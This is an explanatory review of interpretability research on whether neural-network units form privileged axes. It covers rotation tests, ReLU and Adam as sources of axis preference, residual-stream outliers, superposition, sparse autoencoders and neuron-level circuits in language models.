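Khosla and colleagues applied their methods to several kinds of brain recordings and to deep networks trained on natural sights and sounds. They found consistent axes between individual brains, between networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks that deal with the same sense. The match between brains and networks is the most surprising, since the two share neither their parts nor their way of learning. It is also hard to attribute to a quirk of one kind of network.

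This is a good answer to the complaint about Broden's vocabulary, because the score doesn't involve any words. But two networks could share a unit that responds to some odd combination of texture and lighting that nobody would think to name. Recurring axes are therefore evidence against the view that any set of axes is as good as any other, but not evidence that each axis has a simple meaning. To test for that, we still need something like the Broden test, or people who can predict what the unit will do.

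Picking the best partner for each unit has a known weakness, which Khosla and Williams (2023) point out in *Soft Matching Distance*. A network with very many units will seem similar to almost everything. Suppose networks X and Y have three units each, and none of X's units are correlated with Y's. A third network, Z, has copies of all six. Every unit of X and Y has a perfect partner in Z, so Z gets the highest possible score with both networks, even though half its units match nothing in X.

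Their alternative makes every unit count. Each unit of X has an equal share of a fixed total to give away, each unit of Z must receive an equal share, and the score is the best average correlation that any such arrangement allows:

score = max over P of Σ Pᵢⱼ corr(Xᵢ, Zⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from unit i to unit j. In the example, only half of the total can go to true copies, so the score is 0.5 instead of 1. When two networks are the same size, the best arrangement simply pairs the units off one to one. With this measure, Khosla and Williams found that individual units in deep layers, both artificial and biological, were more alike across networks than chance would predict.

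The weakness is serious when you compare a narrow network with a wide one, but less serious in a rotation test. A rotation keeps the number of axes the same, so a wide layer offers as many possible partners after the rotation as before.

You can estimate how close the unit axes come to the best possible ones by searching for the rotation that gives the highest matching score and using that score as a ceiling. De Varda and colleagues report that the unit axes come much closer to this ceiling in vision networks and the sensory areas of the brain than in language models. They still found a smaller but consistent advantage for units in language models.

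Brains have cells that respond selectively to faces, places and food. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that artificial networks also develop units selective for such categories. These categories don't matter to the networks, so their importance to people seems unlikely to explain the shared axes.

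## Why unit axes can differ from other axes

When Bau, Zhou and colleagues rotated the axes of an AlexNet layer, far fewer axes matched a labelled concept, although the rotated layer held exactly the same information. The concepts probably line up with the units because some part of the network treats the unit axes differently from all others. In most image networks, every layer has a ReLU or sigmoid that does this by acting on each unit separately.

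### Rotations that the next layer can undo

Take a network without such a function. Two tables of weights, W₁ and W₂, turn an input x into W₂W₁x, and the activations of the middle layer are W₁x. Now replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Qᵀ, where Q is any rotation. Since QᵀQ is the identity,

(W₂Qᵀ)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x,

and the output stays the same for every input. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, use this example to show how a unit can carry no significant information of its own. The two networks have the same design and make the same errors, so the task gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Yet a unit that measures loops in the first network measures some mixture of things in the second.

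The same trick fails with a ReLU in the middle layer, because it would require ReLU(Qa) to equal Q ReLU(a) for every list of totals a, and the two can differ. Let Q turn each point 45 degrees anticlockwise, so that (a₁, a₂) becomes ((a₁ − a₂)/√2, (a₁ + a₂)/√2).

| Totals a | ReLU(a) | ReLU first, then rotate | Rotate first, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.41, 0) |
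| (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the top row, the order of the two steps changes the output. In the other two rows, rotating first also loses information. The original layer gives different outputs for (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), but if we rotate first, both outputs are (0, 0), so no later layer can distinguish the two inputs.

The rotations in *Network Dissection* were harmless because they acted on a layer's finished output, and the layers above could compensate. But no choice of weights would make a ReLU layer produce the third column of the table, because that column contains a negative number and ReLU outputs are never negative. Training could just as well have ended at the rotated version in the linear network, but not in the ReLU network.

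Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which invertible linear changes made before an activation function can be matched by a linear change after it. For ReLU, you can reorder the units and multiply each one by a positive number, because doubling a unit's input doubles its output. For the sigmoid, you can only reorder them. With no activation function, you can apply any invertible matrix. The changes allowed for ReLU never mix units, and in this sense ReLU singles out the unit axes.

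### Privileged axes

Elhage and colleagues call axes a "privileged basis" when something in the architecture makes them special and so makes features more likely to line up with them. They count the units of convolutional networks as a privileged basis, but not the coordinates of word embeddings, because adjusting the weights that follow can cancel a change to the embedding.

The definition requires only that the architecture encourage features to align with the unit axes, not that they do align. A ReLU privileges the unit axes even before training, when no unit has learned anything. After training, features may still be spread across several units, for instance because of superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues say that a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that features align with units, but makes it meaningful to ask whether a unit is interpretable.

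This also makes the result of the digit experiment somewhat less surprising. The hidden units of a digit classifier normally apply such a function, so their axes are privileged, but that alone does not imply that their top images will be easier to describe than those for random directions.

### Removing the per-unit function

If the ReLU causes concepts to line up with units, removing it should make single units match concepts no better than mixtures of units do. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by repeating the rotation test on three networks that classify ImageNet photographs. The first was a standard ResNet-50, in which each block of layers adds its result to its input and then applies a ReLU. The second was a ResNet-50 that they trained without the ReLU at the end of each block. The third was ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that doesn't have a ReLU there either.

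As the rotation increased, fewer axes matched a concept in the standard ResNet-50, just as in AlexNet, but the number stayed level in the modified ResNet-50. This comparison comes closest to a controlled test of the symmetry argument in an ordinary image classifier, and the results matched the argument's prediction.

Rotation increased the number of interpretable axes in ConvNeXt and in a layer inside the blocks of the modified ResNet-50. The symmetry argument predicts no change, so the increase suggests that the unit axes there are less interpretable than random ones. The networks without the ReLU also had far fewer matching units to begin with, so a rotation could remove fewer. The experiment therefore supports a role for the ReLU, but it doesn't show that the ReLU is the only thing that makes unit axes differ from other axes.

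Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, changed the function instead of removing it. The experiments used autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, because the outputs of a classifier already give each class its own axis and could impose axes on the layers below. Bird compared two versions of tanh, a function much like the sigmoid that squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1. The usual version acts on each unit:

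f(x) = (tanh x₁, tanh x₂, …, tanh xₙ).

The other acts only on the length of the whole list and leaves its direction alone:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x/‖x‖.

The two versions of tanh give the same output for points on the unit axes but different outputs elsewhere. For example, the point (3, 1) lies 18 degrees from the first axis. The usual tanh sends it to (1.00, 0.76), which is 37 degrees from that axis, while the second version sends it to (0.95, 0.32), still at 18 degrees. Only the usual version changes some directions and leaves others, such as the unit axes, unchanged.

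With the usual tanh, the activations tended to cluster around directions that the function singles out, whereas they stayed spread out with the second version. Bird found a similar contrast with variants of ReLU. Earlier experiments, which Bird summarises, applied the function along different axes, and the clusters moved to follow them. Because the data and the task stayed the same, this is good evidence that the change of axes caused the clusters to move.

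These networks are deliberately minimal, and clustering around an axis does not by itself show that the axis stands for a feature people can name. The clustering may also have a drawback, since in preliminary results it was associated with less accurate reproduction of the input.

### Can later layers relearn?

Brown and colleagues tested how much a trained network depends on its axes. They used a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 colour photographs with 92% accuracy. They rotated the first layer's totals before the ReLU, froze that layer, and retrained everything above it. They then did the same to the second layer, and so on up the network.

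Even after retraining, accuracy was significantly lower, and it fell further when the rotation was applied to later layers. The errors were about as large as when the frozen layers had random weights. As a control, Godfrey and colleagues had shuffled and rescaled the units of the same kind of network instead of rotating them. Retraining then recovered much more of the accuracy, so disturbing a frozen layer does not by itself explain the loss.

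Rotating the totals before the ReLU can erase distinctions, as in the last two rows of the table. The retrained AlexNet in the last section did about as well with rotated axes as with its normal ones because the rotation came after the ReLU, where it loses no information.

The weights had adapted to the position of the ReLU, but other weights might have worked equally well. If the rotation had been there from the start of training, the first layer could have cancelled it by learning QᵀW₁ instead of W₁. The network therefore did not necessarily need those particular features on those particular units.

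Brown and colleagues found that separately trained networks end up with different units. They paired the units of two networks one to one to get the best total match. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved the match. Except among the narrowest networks, trained pairs matched less well than untrained pairs.

Khosla and colleagues nevertheless found axes that recur across networks. Both results can be true because Khosla's group compared units with rotated mixtures of units, while Brown's group compared trained networks with untrained ones. The units of trained networks may match each other better than random mixtures do, but less well than untrained units, which perhaps all respond to simple things such as colour.

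When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another, froze them, and trained new layers on top, the later units of the two networks matched much better. This worked in ConvNeXt and in vision transformers, where each block adds its result to a running sum instead of replacing what came before.

### The residual stream

That running sum is the hard case for the symmetry argument. A transformer, the design behind most language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token and passes it from layer to layer. This list is the residual stream. Each layer reads it through one table of weights, does its computation elsewhere, and adds the result back through another table. If h is the list, a layer of ordinary units (an MLP layer) changes it to

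h + W_out σ(W_in h).

The function σ acts on the units inside the MLP layer and never on the coordinates of h. So we can replace h with Rh for any rotation R, provided that we also replace every W_in with W_in Rᵀ and every W_out with R W_out:

Rh + R W_out σ(W_in RᵀRh) = R(h + W_out σ(W_in h)).

If we rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it to match, the model's answers stay the same. This also works for attention layers, which move information between tokens. By this argument, the units of an MLP layer have a privileged basis and the coordinates of the residual stream do not. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) classified them the same way.

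In real models, the axes are not interchangeable. Tim Dettmers had reported that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should be spread over all the coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause of this asymmetry in a model with 200 million weights and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates produced outliers.

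They measured kurtosis, which rises when a few values in a list are extreme. For a list with an average of zero, it is the mean of the fourth powers divided by the square of the mean of the squares. Numbers from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3, and the stream's coordinates should too, on average, if every feature points in a random direction. In a list of 1,280 normally distributed numbers with a standard deviation of 1, changing one value to 20 raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 74. A random rotation then spreads that 20 over all the coordinates, roughly 0.56 in each, and brings the kurtosis back to about 3. Elhage and colleagues saw this pattern in their model, where the kurtosis was far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a rotation.

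They then ruled out two possible causes of the outliers. The first was LayerNorm, a step that rescales the stream before a layer reads it and depends slightly on the axes. When they replaced it with a version that doesn't depend on the axes, the outliers remained and, if anything, became more pronounced. The second was rounding error, since computers store these numbers with limited precision, but rotating the whole trained model barely changed its performance.

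Next they trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the normal one. When all the layers shared one rotation, the outliers vanished from the stream but appeared in the coordinates the layers used. When each layer had its own rotation, the outliers nearly disappeared. So the outliers aren't necessary for good performance, and they seem to build up when many layers use the same axes. Only the method of training remained on the list.

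### What Adam does to the axes

Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient g, which gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. Rotate the coordinates of the weights and the gradient rotates with them, so the step is the same step in new coordinates. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, gives each weight its own step size. Leaving out some small corrections, it changes weight i by

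−η mᵢ/√vᵢ,

where η sets the overall pace, mᵢ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and vᵢ is a running average of their squares. A weight with small gradients therefore takes almost as large a step as a weight with big ones.

Suppose the first gradient is (3, 1). Gradient descent moves along −(3, 1) whatever coordinates we use. Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so it moves along −(1, 1). If we first rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83) and Adam again moves along −(1, 1), which is −(1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces this to Adam's squaring of the gradient entries, because squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. Adam takes the same step after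 a rotation only if the rotation just reorders coordinates or flips their signs.

Singh also tested this in a transformer. An attention head compares tokens using two tables of weights, and rotating both tables together leaves the comparison unchanged. Singh trained two copies of a transformer that differed only by such a rotation. The copies stayed equivalent, up to rounding error, under gradient descent and under a version of Adam that uses one step size for all the weights in a table. Under ordinary Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their two tables differed by 56%.

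This shows that Adam depends on the axes, but not that it causes the outliers. Caples and Neuhaus tested that in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* (2024) by training the same 12-million-weight language model twice on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, which also ignores the choice of axes. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with momentum. The momentum run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is why people don't train large models this way.

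They call the result conclusive. It nearly is for this one small model, since the run with outliers and the run without them ended at the same loss. It is less certain to hold for models thousands of times larger, and they leave open how Adam's step sizes make features line up with coordinates. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reaches a similar diagnosis and proposes a modified Adam that computes its running averages in rotated coordinates to prevent outliers.

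Taking Adam's axes away may make training worse. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found that Adam trains transformers less well when they randomly rotate the space of weights. This is consistent with the 2023 models that trained well with rotated streams, because those rotations acted on activations, and Adam still treated each stored weight separately.

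An outlier unit is also not necessarily meaningful, though some have an identifiable function. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces outlier coordinates in the last layer of many models to a tendency to predict frequent words, which the other coordinates can cancel when the context calls for a rarer one. But a few dozen outliers among 1,280 coordinates are little evidence about the rest.

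### Twelve language models

de Varda and colleagues tested the ordinary coordinates. They took the residual streams of 12 language models from six families, from GPT-2 with 124 million weights to a LLaMA model with 3 billion. Three of the 12 were Mamba models, which carry information between tokens without attention. For each model they compared the unit axes with ten random rotations, and with the rotation that gives the highest score on the matching test from Khosla's group, which pairs each target with its best partner among the axes.

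The researchers first ran 627 sentences through each model and matched a small Pythia model with the units of each of the others. The average correlation was 0.27 for the unit axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference, more precisely 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), had the same sign in all 12 pairs. A second Pythia model of the same size, trained from a different random start, matched better overall (0.30), but rotation lowered its score by a similar amount, so a shared design doesn't seem to be what makes the axes agree.

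The second targets came from brain scans of people reading the same sentences. Each target was a voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, in the regions that process language. Rotation lowered the score from 0.065 to 0.054 in one set of scans and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and all 12 models showed a drop in both. The correlations are tiny partly because the scans are noisy. Even in the most reliable voxels, two readings of the same sentences correlated at only about 0.1. The second result becomes marginal if only positive correlations count as matches. The researchers attribute this to a quirk in the late layers of the largest GPT-2.

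Finally, they used properties of language that a person can name. Some were yes-or-no labels, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Others were ratings of how strongly people associate a word with each sense, or how pleasant they find the word.

| Property | Advantage of units over random mixtures | Models in which units did better | Score with the optimal rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
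| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Correct categories (caterpillars are insects) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Ratings for the senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Ratings for emotion | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The grammar result is an average over 12 kinds of construction. The advantage seemed larger for errors in the form of a word, such as an irregular plural, than for errors in the structure of the sentence.

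The optimal rotation beat the unit axes in every model and on every target. With all the language voxels included, the scores in the first set of brain scans were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for unit axes and 0.057 for the optimal rotation, so the unit axes covered about a third of the distance from random to best. The fraction is about the same in the second set. The researchers describe the gap as larger for the other models and for the properties of language.

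A single rotation fitted to all the properties at once did just as well as a separate rotation for each property, so the optimal rotation's success doesn't depend on finding different axes for each one. But it doesn't follow that the layer has a hidden set of axes that are all meaningful. The properties amount to 23 targets, and the streams have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so a rotation could give each target its own axis and leave all the other axes as obscure as before.

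de Varda and colleagues also predicted each property from all the coordinates together and looked at the weights. In every model, a few units carried more of the total weight than a few rotated axes did. They suggest that this could keep different computations from interfering with one another, but they didn't test it.

### How much the small differences support

A correlation of 0.27 means that a unit's best partner in another model accounts for about 7% of its variation, compared with about 6% for a random mixture. Rotation removes about a twelfth of the match here, whereas it would remove nearly all of the match if the two models' units matched perfectly.

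The average advantage was positive for every target at each of the four depths that the researchers checked, and statistically significant in 28 of those 32 cases. If the axes were arbitrary, the difference would average zero, with about half the models on each side. The consistency of the advantage is strong evidence that the coordinates of the residual stream are not completely interchangeable, and de Varda and colleagues call them "partially canonical".

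Such a slight advantage is poor support for reading a single coordinate as a feature. On these figures, labeling coordinate 500 of a residual stream from its top sentences works only slightly better than labeling a random direction. This fits the study of BERT, in which people found patterns about equally often for coordinates and random directions, although that study was too small to detect a difference this slight.

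A weak preference also allows training to arrive at many different sets of directions. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) inserted fixed rotations into the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer, and models with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. Two models trained from different random starts without an inserted rotation represented their concepts in sets of directions almost at right angles to each other. That seems compatible with a slight tendency for some units to recur, since Oskin compared whole sets of directions, while de Varda's group looked for the best match for each unit.

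The advantage of the unit axes comes mostly from training, and the model's design contributes little by itself, if anything. De Varda and colleagues followed pairs of Pythia models of five sizes. The two models in each pair differed only in their random start. Before training, the difference between unit axes and random ones averaged 0.003, which could be chance. By the end it averaged 0.014, and most of the growth came after the first fifth of training.

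We would expect this growth during training if Adam were responsible, but other causes could also produce it, and nobody has repeated this comparison on models trained with plain gradient descent. De Varda and colleagues propose a way Adam could have this effect. Adam separately adjusts each weight from an MLP unit to a coordinate of the residual stream. If a coordinate ends up taking most of its input from a few MLP units, it may respond to the same things they do. The MLP applies its activation function to each unit separately, so the units' axes are privileged by design, and similar units may recur across models. The size of the effect in the residual stream is therefore weak evidence of how interpretable the MLP units are.

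## Units that respond to several things, and features that lie between units

Even when the unit axes are special, a single unit can be hard to describe because it may respond to several things that seem unrelated. Such a unit is called polysemantic. One explanation is that a layer's features lie in directions between its units. If so, a few mixtures of units should be more meaningful than the units themselves, but most random mixtures should not.

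### One feature or two?

Szegedy and colleagues captioned the top images for one MNIST unit "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke". The unit may be polysemantic, or the caption may be a clumsy description of a single feature. We could test this by showing the network images that contain only the arc at the top of a 2, or only its base. If the arc excites the unit and the base doesn't, the base was in the top images only because 2s have one. If neither excites the unit on its own but the diagonal between them does, the unit responds to one feature, which the caption doesn't describe.

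An arc and a base that both excite the unit may still share a shape. If that shape is what excites the unit, the unit should respond to other images that contain it and not to images without it. We can also trace the activation back to the layer below. If one group of units there supplies most of the unit's weighted sum for arcs and a different group supplies most of it for bases, the two responses have separate causes. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) splits polysemantic units into purer features by identifying the circuits behind them.

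A unit can be activated by separate causes and still represent a single feature. A unit in a language model might respond to "dog" and "chien" through different inputs, and most people would still say it detects dogs. A unit might also track a single concept that nobody recognises. A comment on the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. A researcher who knew little thermodynamics might look at the examples that activate it most strongly and see no common theme.

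The answer therefore depends partly on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues lean towards defining a feature as a property that would reliably have its own unit in a sufficiently large network, though they admit that this is slightly circular. By that definition, the MNIST caption describes two features if larger digit networks reliably have one unit for the upper round stroke and another for the lower straight one.

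Researchers still disagree about the most famous polysemantic unit, number 4e:55 in GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1). In 2020, Nick Cammarata and his co-authors presented it as responding to two unrelated things, cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the AI company Goodfire, argued that cat faces and car fronts share a pointed, V-shaped contour, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the unit fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

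The pool table is good evidence for a shared shape, since nobody would have predicted it from the label "cats or cars". But a few examples can't show how well "V shape" describes the unit's responses over its whole range. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to clarify that the unit still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. If a cat activates the unit much more than an equally clear V without a cat, the shape is only part of the explanation.

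### Three features in two units

The best-known explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training a small network to store five invented features in two numbers and then recover them, with a ReLU on each recovered value. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% inactivity, it stored all five in a pentagon.

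Triangles also appear in these experiments, and a triangle is simple enough to work out by hand. Give three features the directions

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87),

which are 120 degrees apart. If the features have values f₁, f₂ and f₃, the layer stores the point h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃. To read a feature back, take the score of h along that feature's direction. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so for the first feature this gives

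⟨h, w₁⟩ = f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃.

The last two terms are interference from the other features. A ReLU removes it completely when only one feature is active, but not otherwise.

| Features with value 1 | Stored point h | Scores along w₁, w₂, w₃ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

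When two features are active, the network recovers each at half its true value. When three are active, they cancel out, and the layer stores the same point as it does for an input with no active features.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each one independently has the value 1 with probability p and is otherwise 0. The squared error is 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, so the average error is

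0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³.

The alternative is to give two features a unit each, drop the third, and always guess its average value, p. This has an average error of p(1 − p). When p is 0.1, the triangle's error is about 0.017 and the alternative's is 0.09, but when p is 0.5, the triangle's is 0.56 and the alternative's is 0.25. The errors are equal when p is one third, so superposition is better for sparse (rarely active) features.

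The ReLU is essential for this. Shi and colleagues discuss an even smaller case, with two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of the variation in both, but the best linear readout still recovers only half of it.

In the triangle, the first unit happens to lie along w₁. If we turn the triangle by 45 degrees, the first unit's activation becomes 0.71f₁ − 0.97f₂ + 0.26f₃, so it rises with both the first and third features. At most one of the three feature directions can lie along a unit axis, because the axes are 90 degrees apart and the directions are 120 degrees apart. Some units must therefore respond to more than one feature, however training turns the triangle.

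Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of units, so larger layers have room for many more features. In a layer of 100 units with 1,000 features in scattered directions, for example, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.1, positive or negative, with any one feature, and only about 0.3 with the closest. The score along a random direction therefore mixes many features, several of which contribute almost as much as the closest one. The score along a feature's own direction includes that feature's full value, plus or minus only about a tenth of the value of each other feature.

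If superposition is right, the 1,000 feature directions should be far more meaningful than nearly all random ones. The units should be no better than random directions if feature directions are unrelated to the axes, and somewhat better if training moves features towards the axes. De Varda and colleagues found this order in language models, with random axes matching worst, units slightly better and an optimised rotation best. Superposition also fits the digit experiment, since the top images for a random direction can look alike even if the direction is a poor detector of what they share.

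But a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. In the layer with two loop detectors, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gave a coordinate that responded to both kinds of loop, although the layer had only two features, still at right angles. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by overlapping feature directions rather than by what single units respond to. In a preliminary report, Lecomte argues that features can also end up sharing a unit by accident, rather than because the network has too few units.

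Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of what they found in small networks applies to real ones. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clear examples of both superposition and units that respond to a single feature in language models.

### Finding better directions in image networks

If features lie between units, a search should find directions that are more interpretable than the units. David Klindt and colleagues searched for such directions in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They scored each direction with their interpretability index, the average similarity among its top five images. They mostly measured similarity with a program that compares how an image network responds to two images.

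They first checked the program against people's choices in the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues. It predicted those choices moderately well in the earlier layers of a ResNet-50, scoring up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did worse in later layers, so they ran their search in an early layer with 256 units. They searched a ResNet-50 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, whereas the people had judged units in networks trained on ImageNet.

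To find directions, they used K-means, an algorithm that sorts the activation lists φ(x) into K groups of similar lists. The centre of each group gives a direction. With K set to 256, the number of units, these directions scored higher than the units, whichever layer of the comparison program they used. Using 128 or 512 groups made little difference. On an arbitrary scale where higher is better, the K-means directions scored −0.0159 on average, compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder they tried.

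The researchers also had a program do the task that people had done, picking which of two new images excites a direction more. The program did better on the K-means directions than on units, even when all the images came from the middle of the range rather than the top. This advantage was largest when the program compared images by colour and smaller when it compared them by category.

They also added together the activations of the two units in every possible pair, 32,640 in all. Most sums were less interpretable than the better unit of the pair, but a good fraction were more interpretable. This fits the idea that useful mixtures exist but are a minority. The comparison is strict, though, because a sum can be more interpretable than most units and still be less interpretable than the better unit in its pair.

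K-means has an advantage in this comparison because it groups images with similar activations, and the index gives a high score to directions whose top images look similar. In the made-up layer of ten digit clusters, the top images for the centre of the 6s would all be 6s, so that direction would score highly whether or not the network used it. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between units and K-means directions in untrained networks. Their results are good evidence that some directions in this layer are more interpretable than its units, but they aren't good evidence that training created those directions.

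### How a sparse autoencoder searches

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy a layer's activations through a longer list in which only a few entries are active. If a is the list of activations, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b) + c) and then â = W_dec f + b,

where â is the copy, and b and c are lists of biases. The rows of W_enc are the input directions, and the columns of W_dec are the output directions. A common version learns all these numbers by minimising

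‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m),

while keeping the output directions at length 1. The first part penalises a bad copy and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the balance between them. Other versions keep only the k largest entries and set the rest to 0.

The triangle shows why the second part favours feature directions. When only the second feature is active, the layer stores the point (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with output directions along the unit axes needs 0.5 of the negative first axis and 0.87 of the second to build this point, a total activity of 1.37. An autoencoder with w₂ as one of its output directions needs a total of only 1. Averaged over the three features, the total is about 1.24 with the unit axes and 1 with the feature directions.

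The method assumes that a few active entries describe each input well. If two features in the triangle are active, an autoencoder with w₁, w₂ and w₃ as its input and output directions gives each of them half its true value, as in the table.

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on small networks whose features they knew in advance. Each network had to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units, and each feature was active 10% of the time. In every network, the autoencoder's 64 entries matched the known features better than the units did.

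The researchers also compared pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting points. The two networks stored many of the same features but spread them differently over their units. With 16 or 32 units, the autoencoder entries matched much better across a pair than the units did. With 32, where both networks stored nearly all the features, the match was almost perfect. With 8 units, the match got worse instead, perhaps because the two networks had few features in common.

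We can use their theory to estimate how strongly a random direction would correlate with individual features. A unit that recovers a feature would have a correlation of 1 with it. If a unit mixes n independent features equally, its correlation with each is 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three features but only about 0.13 for a direction that mixes all 64.

In real networks nobody knows the true features or how many there are, and the evidence is more mixed. Longon and colleagues found that autoencoders also improved the match between ImageNet networks in deep layers. But Zimmermann and colleagues had found no systematic difference between units and autoencoder directions in one layer of an image network. Korznikov and colleagues compared learned directions with random ones, but not with units.

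### Circuits made of units

Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because researchers doubted that units could serve as building blocks. Marks, Rager and colleagues considered polysemantic units unsuitable for many uses, so they used autoencoder features to build circuits, the small parts of a network responsible for particular behaviours. If features are spread over many units, circuits made of units should be much larger than circuits made of features.

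They don't have to be, according to Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP units, on a task that Marks and colleagues had used, in which a model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". For each kind of sentence, they selected a circuit using 300 pairs of examples and tested it on 40 others.

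To select the units, they estimated how much each one contributes to the model's preference for the right verb. They changed the subject from plural to singular, recorded how much the unit's activation changed, and multiplied this by the gradient of the preference. They kept the units with the largest estimates and fixed all the others at their average activations. A circuit's faithfulness is then

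(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

where m is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one, for the circuit, for a model with every unit at its average, and for the full model. If these are 3.8, 0 and 4, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse and fixed only the circuit's units at their averages, which should remove the preference.

With about 200 units, counting a unit separately at each token, the circuits came close to perfect on both tests. They did about as well as circuits of the same size made from sparse autoencoder features.

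Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders. The first is that earlier work used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which come after a table of weights has mixed the units together. Using the units themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Comparing the units with these coordinates is similar to comparing them with arbitrary axes, but it is less controlled than a rotation because the output also has fewer coordinates. The second reason is the way the gradient was calculated. A better method, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed for each input, closed the rest of the gap.

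They then traced how a version of the model trained for chat answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The program found 257 units with high estimates for this question, and the researchers picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. For five of the six groups, changing the activations altered the model's top answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas units, the model named the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single unit switched most answers from the capital to the state.

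These interventions are stronger evidence than a row of top examples, because they test whether the units affect the answer as their descriptions predict. But the researchers chose the 23 units because of their descriptions, so the results don't show how meaningful the other 234 are. A small circuit can also be hard to interpret. If 200 polysemantic units control the choice between "is" and "are", each of them may also do unrelated things in other sentences. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many units for a person to interpret easily.

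They nevertheless recommend making full use of units before turning to autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations imperfectly, so a circuit made from its features leaves out part of what the model does or needs an extra term for the error. The autoencoder may also split one feature into several. Units don't have these problems, because the model itself computes with them. De Varda and colleagues see their own results as complementary to this work.

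### Are units already clean?

Cammarata goes further in his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the evidence for polysemantic units in early networks, and that ordinary, mostly fixable problems, rather than superposition, produced that evidence. In his view, an apparently arbitrary mixture is usually one central concept with its offshoots, a pattern he calls recursive generalisation. IBTimes UK gives his example of a language-model unit that responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself".

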